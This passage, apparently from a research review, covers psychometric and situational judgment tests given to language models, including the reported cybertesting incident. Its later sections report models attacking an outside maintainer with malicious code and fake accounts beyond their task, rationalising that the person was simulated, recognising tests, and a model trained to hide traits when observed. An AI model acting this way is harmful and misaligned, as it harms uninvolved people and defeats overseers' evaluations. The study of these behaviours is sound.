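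However, "ruthless" and "strategic" come close to describing Machiavellianism, so the instruction nearly named the answers it was meant to elicit. The explicit legal prompt had a smaller effect. It asked models to simulate severe psychological impairment, which differs from being manipulative or grandiose. GPT-4.1 left between 37.4% and 61.1% of the items unanswered under some explicit instructions, particularly in the legal setting, so its scores there describe only the items it answered.

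The prompts without explicit instructions are better evidence of how models answer when they aren't told to make a good impression, but they changed the role as well as the incentive. A model told that a court is reviewing its readiness for release may answer in the role of a prisoner, which could explain why two models' psychopathy scores rose when the prompt gave them a reason to look good. A prompt describing the same role with nothing at stake would have helped to separate the effect of the role from that of the incentive.

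### What would an honest answer be?

An answer is faked only if it departs from an undistorted one. The student who claims to plan her week but usually goes out with friends could have given an undistorted answer. For a model, researchers have substituted its answer to a single question, its answer when the prompt promises privacy, or its answer when told to be honest. Each of these is also a response to a prompt, and they may not agree. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that less desirable values such as hedonism are missing from models' answers to direct questions but appear in their answers to indirect ones. This difference would look like concealment in a person, but in a model it could equally mean that the two kinds of question call up different patterns from its training.

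Okada and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assigning each persona its traits. If a persona is described as very disorganised and the model answers that it makes plans and sticks to them, the answer misrepresents the persona. This gives "distortion" a clear meaning, but only within the role. Distortion in this sense doesn't measure GPT-5's own traits or show whether GPT-5 intended to mislead anyone.

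Intention is even harder to establish. *Personality testing of large language models* acknowledges that a model's answers might come from self-reflection, from language processing without awareness, or from chance. Popa and colleagues keep the terms "faking good" and "faking bad" for their conditions, but they interpret the results as evidence of how models adapt their answers to incentives and social expectations, not as intentional impression management.

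A more cautious view is that a questionnaire score describes only how a model tends to respond to a particular prompt. Okada and colleagues explicitly interpret their scores this way, and *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses questionnaires as probes, without combining the results into a personality score. On this view, researchers can measure how much an instruction changes a model's answers without deciding which answers are true. They would have to report the prompt with each score, because a model's conscientiousness score may change with the instruction.

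This view is compatible with models having stable dispositions. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too soon that they have none, since many items assume a body or a social life, such as one about liking parties, and may be unsuitable for models. But predicting how a model will behave at work requires more than a description of its answers. Peeters and Lievens could check their students' SJT scores against grades, whereas Okada and colleagues could check the models' scores only against the descriptions in the prompts. That check shows that a model can portray a conscientious person, but it doesn't show whether the model will do careful work.

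## Language models answering situational judgment tests

A model describes itself when it answers a questionnaire, whereas in an SJT it chooses between several plausible actions. To do well, it has to work out which action the experts preferred.

### Do models know the keyed answers?

Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave a German teamwork SJT to five chatbots, ten times each, and compared them with 276 pilot applicants. In one of its 12 situations, two team members argue heatedly about a shared task, each convinced that their own solution is best. The options, in paraphrase, are:

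- (a) suggest a colleague who is not involved as a mediator;
- (b) ask to continue the discussion another day;
- (c) refute the other person's arguments until they give in;
- (d) hold firm in defence of the best solution.

The test uses knowledge instructions, so respondents mark what one should and should not do. They gain a point for each match with the key and lose one for marking the best option as worst or the worst as best, so scores range from –24 to +24. The key is based on ratings by 109 experts, who had worked as team development consultants for nearly 16 years on average. The key was not public, so the chatbots could not have looked it up or memorised it.

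| Respondent | Average score | Difference from applicants, in applicants' standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 | 1.59 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 | 1.01 |
| You.com assistant | 16.8 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 | 0.09 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 | –0.09 |

Claude, Copilot and You.com scored significantly higher than the applicants, while ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same. The applicants were a strong comparison group, because they wanted the job and pilot applicants tend to do well on SJTs. If the applicants' scores follow a bell curve, Claude's average was higher than about 94% of them.

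The chatbots' mistakes were mostly mild. Across all their choices, they picked the right option 70% of the time, the next best 19% of the time and the opposite of the right one only 1% of the time. In one situation, however, 59% of the applicants identified the best option, while none of the chatbots did in any of their 50 attempts. Gemini and You.com were also inconsistent, each marking the same option as best in one run and worst in another.

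Models also do well on related tests. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so the scores are a poor measure of what models can do today.

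These results fit earlier evidence that the approved answers to many SJTs are close to common knowledge. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) take such scores to suggest that models have acquired a common-sense ethics that helps them navigate complex situations. Mittelstädt and colleagues conclude more narrowly that models may be able to recognise and recommend appropriate behaviour but would not necessarily behave that way. The narrower conclusion is safer because the chatbots only had to name the best and worst options.

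### An applicant with a chatbot

Knowledge instructions, which are meant to prevent faking, offer no protection if a chatbot can tell applicants which answer is right. An applicant who copies the chatbot's answers does not have to misreport her habits or guess what the employer wants.

How much an applicant gains by copying a chatbot's answers depends on the chatbot. If the employer had accepted the top quarter of the pilot applicants, the pass mark would have been about 16.4, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Someone who copied Claude would almost certainly have passed, while someone who copied ChatGPT or Gemini would almost certainly have failed. An applicant who would have scored 18 unaided would have lost points by copying any of the chatbots except Claude.

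If one applicant in ten copied Claude's answers and the employer still accepted a quarter of all applicants, the copiers would take about 40% of the places, and everyone else's chance of being accepted would fall from 25% to about 17%. If every applicant copied the same chatbot, the remaining differences in score would come from the chatbot's inconsistency and would contain no information about the applicants.

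Asking for ratings instead of picks would not help much. Mittelstädt and colleagues also had the chatbots rate how effective each option was, and the chatbots' average ratings correlated between 0.78 and 0.87 with the experts'. Standardised scoring penalises ratings in proportion to 1 – *r*, where *r* is their correlation with the key, so a correlation of 0.87 incurs 13% of the penalty for a correlation of zero.

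These calculations assume that applicants copy all of the chatbot's answers. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) likewise treated the model as the candidate, putting models through hiring evaluations like those technology companies use. Real applicants can overrule a chatbot, and whether that helps or hurts them depends on whether they can tell when it is wrong. To measure the effect of chatbot help, researchers would have to assign applicants at random to take the same SJT with or without a chatbot.

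### Scenarios without a right answer

If models can already identify the approved answers, an SJT with a scoring key reveals little about how they differ in other respects. Some researchers have therefore written scenarios to profile models rather than grade them.

Yost and colleagues started with 20 police scenarios written by psychologists. Each offers six reasonable response options, one for each trait in HEXACO, a personality framework that adds honesty-humility to five traits resembling the Big Five. A language model then produced many variations. The researchers had models from the Gemma and Qwen families answer as invented police officers, collecting about four million answers. Most of the reported results come from a small model, Gemma-3-4b.

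Making every option reasonable should reduce the effect of social desirability, but reasonable options can still differ in how good they sound. Yost and colleagues checked the scenarios using ratings of realism, ethical tension, fairness and how well each option fitted its trait. The ratings did not cover desirability, which Okada and colleagues used to match their pairs of questionnaire statements. A preference for the honest option could therefore reflect either the invented officer's character or the appeal of honesty.

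Trait scores from the scenarios correlated only 0.25 to 0.35 with scores from a HEXACO questionnaire, so the two methods measure largely different things. The scenario scores usually predicted results on other tests better. For example, agreeableness measured by the scenarios correlated 0.70 with a test of emotional intelligence, compared with 0.51 when measured by the questionnaire.

Agreeableness, openness, emotionality and honesty-humility were associated with higher scores on that test but lower scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Conscientiousness and extraversion showed the reverse pattern. The format may create some of this contrast. If a trait's score is the number of times a model picks the option that represents it, the six scores always add up to the number of scenarios. Their covariances with any other test must then add up to zero,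 so if some traits are positively related to that test, others must be negatively related.

Differences between scenarios also explained 38.9% of the variation in responses, while average differences between the invented officers explained only 3.8%. Someone who wants to know how a model will act in a given role should therefore test it in many situations.

### Models before and after tuning

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Safety tuning is part of this second stage. Researchers can test whether tuning moves models towards approved answers by giving the same scenarios to models with and without tuning.

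In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave language models TRAIT, a test of 8,000 scenarios covering the Big Five and the Dark Triad. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 questionnaire items into scenarios with four options, two typical of someone high on the trait and two of someone low on it. In a sample of 200, two psychologists could tell the high options from the low ones 97.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the options measure what they should, but it also means that anyone who wants to look good can see which options to choose.

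A model scores from 0 to 100 depending on how strongly it favours the high-trait options, so choosing at random gives 50. The table compares five tuned models with four pretrained ones and also gives Llama2-7B's scores across two stages of tuning. Instruction tuning trains a model on example answers, and preference tuning trains it on comparisons between better and worse answers.

| Trait | Pretrained models | Tuned models | Llama2-7B: change after instruction tuning | Llama2-7B: further change after preference tuning |
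|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 66.7 | 78.3 | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 81.7 | 91.0 | +10.4 | –0.8 |
| Openness | 67.8 | 56.3 | –8.2 | –0.1 |
| Extraversion | 46.9 | 32.8 | –22.9 | +1.6 |
| Dark Triad (average) | 27.0 | 9.3 | –41.0 | –0.2 |

The comparison between groups is weak evidence about tuning, because the tuned group includes GPT-4 and Claude, which differ from the small pretrained models in much more than tuning. Following a single model, Llama2-7B, avoids this problem. Nearly all of its change came from instruction tuning, which the training data may explain. The balance between high-trait and low-trait text in the instruction data matched the direction of the change for seven of the eight traits, while the preference data were almost evenly balanced.

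The large fall in Llama2-7B's Dark Triad scores may not mean that it lost any dark tendencies. Lee and colleagues report an average fall of 81.1%. For a fall of 41 points to be 81% of the original score, that score must have been about 50, which is what random choice would give. The pretrained model may have been unable to answer the questions sensibly, in which case tuning taught it to answer them and to prefer approved answers at the same time.

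Other pretrained models already leaned towards approved answers. On conscientiousness, the pretrained group averaged 31.7 points above chance, compared with 41.0 for the tuned group. On agreeableness and the Dark Triad, the pretrained group was more than half as far from chance as the tuned group. Models seem to learn much of what people approve of from ordinary text, before tuning.

Tuning doesn't always push models towards the more flattering answer either. People generally regard openness and extraversion as desirable, yet tuned models scored lower on both. In one scenario, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks sociable instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. A model that suggests walking alone gets a low extraversion score, although this is sensible advice for someone who wants peace. The tuned models may have scored lower because they were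 better at giving people what they asked for.

Questionnaires give a different result for openness. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared six small pretrained models with their tuned versions. The tuned versions described themselves as about 1.5 standard deviations more open, half a standard deviation more agreeable and one standard deviation less neurotic. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that tuning can make a model describe itself as adventurous while its advice becomes more cautious.

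Neither study isolates the effect of safety tuning. Lee and colleagues suggest that training aimed at safety may explain the tuned models' low Dark Triad scores, but they measured the effect of instruction tuning followed by preference tuning in Llama2-7B. Testing the suggestion would require two copies of a model, tuned identically except that only one received the safety data.

### Should-do and would-do questions for models

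The walking scenario ends with "What should I do?", so an answer is advice to someone else. TRAIT nevertheless treats it as a sign of the model's own personality. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to write scenario questions for models, and the instructions gave "What would you do?" and "What do you think about this?" as examples of suitable endings.

None of these studies set out to compare should-do and would-do versions of the same items, so they do not show whether models answer the two differently. If developers reward a model for approved answers however the question is worded, it may learn to answer both versions the same way, much as applicants' would-do answers move closer to their should-do answers when the stakes are high.

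A small gap would be hard to interpret, though. As with applicants, the two scores match if respondents report ideal conduct regardless of what they would do, or if they really would do what is best.

Researchers can tell these cases apart in people by asking the same questions when nothing is at stake. No corresponding condition exists for a model, because a promise of privacy is itself part of the prompt. A model also has no job to win, and any reward for approved answers came during training, so removing the incentive at the time of the test may leave the habit of giving them in place.

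Training can change a model's behavior as well as its answers. An applicant who marks the planning option to get a university place will probably go out with friends as often as before, but a model that learns to recommend honesty may also become more honest in its work. The answers it was trained to give would then describe its behavior accurately. Researchers can find out only by comparing its answers with its conduct, for example by asking it about a shortcut that breaks the rules of its task and then giving it the chance to take one.

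| Should-do answer | Would-do answer | Conduct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuses | Training changed conduct as well as answers |
| Refuse | Refuse | Takes the shortcut | Training changed answers more than conduct |
| Refuse | Take it | Takes the shortcut | The model knows the approved answer but predicts its own conduct correctly |

A model in the second row need not be faking, because it may be unable to predict what it will do.

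Researchers can also get around the missing baseline by giving a model a known disposition. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-235B on 598 examples of responses typical of dark personalities, then tested it on a Dark Triad questionnaire it had not seen in training. Under standard conditions it scored low, particularly on psychopathy. When the researchers told it that the evaluation was for internal use only and that it could be completely honest, it scored high on all three traits. The original model, told to play a dark character, scored high in both conditions.

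The researchers conclude that the trained model had learned to hide its dark traits when observed. A simpler explanation may be that the model was trained to write like dark characters, and a promise of secrecy prompts darker answers because it resembles situations in which such characters speak frankly. Under either explanation, the standard questionnaire did not detect a disposition that the researchers had trained into the model.

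### Stated judgments and conduct

Han and colleagues tested whether models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior. They gave 12 tuned models personality questionnaires and a set of tasks adapted from psychology. One task, a card game, measured risk-taking. Another measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

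About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction predicted by research on people, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to play an agreeable character greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

The study's design may explain part of the failure. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so they tested whether small changes in a model's self-description went along with changes in its behaviour. Tuning had made those self-descriptions more stable, so they varied too little to predict much. The largest Qwen model did better than chance, with 82% of links in the expected direction, so the failure may not extend to every model. An SJT might also predict behaviour better than the questionnaires used in the study, because its items describe specific situations.

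A security incident allowed a closer comparison of a model's judgment of an action with its conduct. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off.

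Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work up to the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let it continue or asked it about the situation. Once the summary had about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

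The questions concerned the facts and the rules, so they resemble should-do questions. An SJT would score the model's answers as correct. The model could give them without hiding anything, so the gap between its answers and its conduct is not evidence of faking. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have affected the model's answers to direct questions more than its conduct during long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the details of its training.

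An SJT also makes it explicit that there is a decision to make, which a long task does not. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In many runs, the model may not have weighed the harm at all until someone asked. When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking the person was simulated, such as the maintainer's use of AI coding tools. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers identified supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead.

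Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack, although they answered, when asked, that it would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the same answer but never attacked. An SJT item on this point would therefore have given all seven much the same score, so it could not have predicted which models would attack. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three models.

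The other models also had an unusual starting point, because they took over an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore ran 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model had to decide for itself whether to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. GPT-5.5 never did, although it had often continued the attack in the recreated incident, so continuing another model's plan and starting a new one are evidently different tests of conduct.

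Good conduct in a simulation can have several causes too. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to raise the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.
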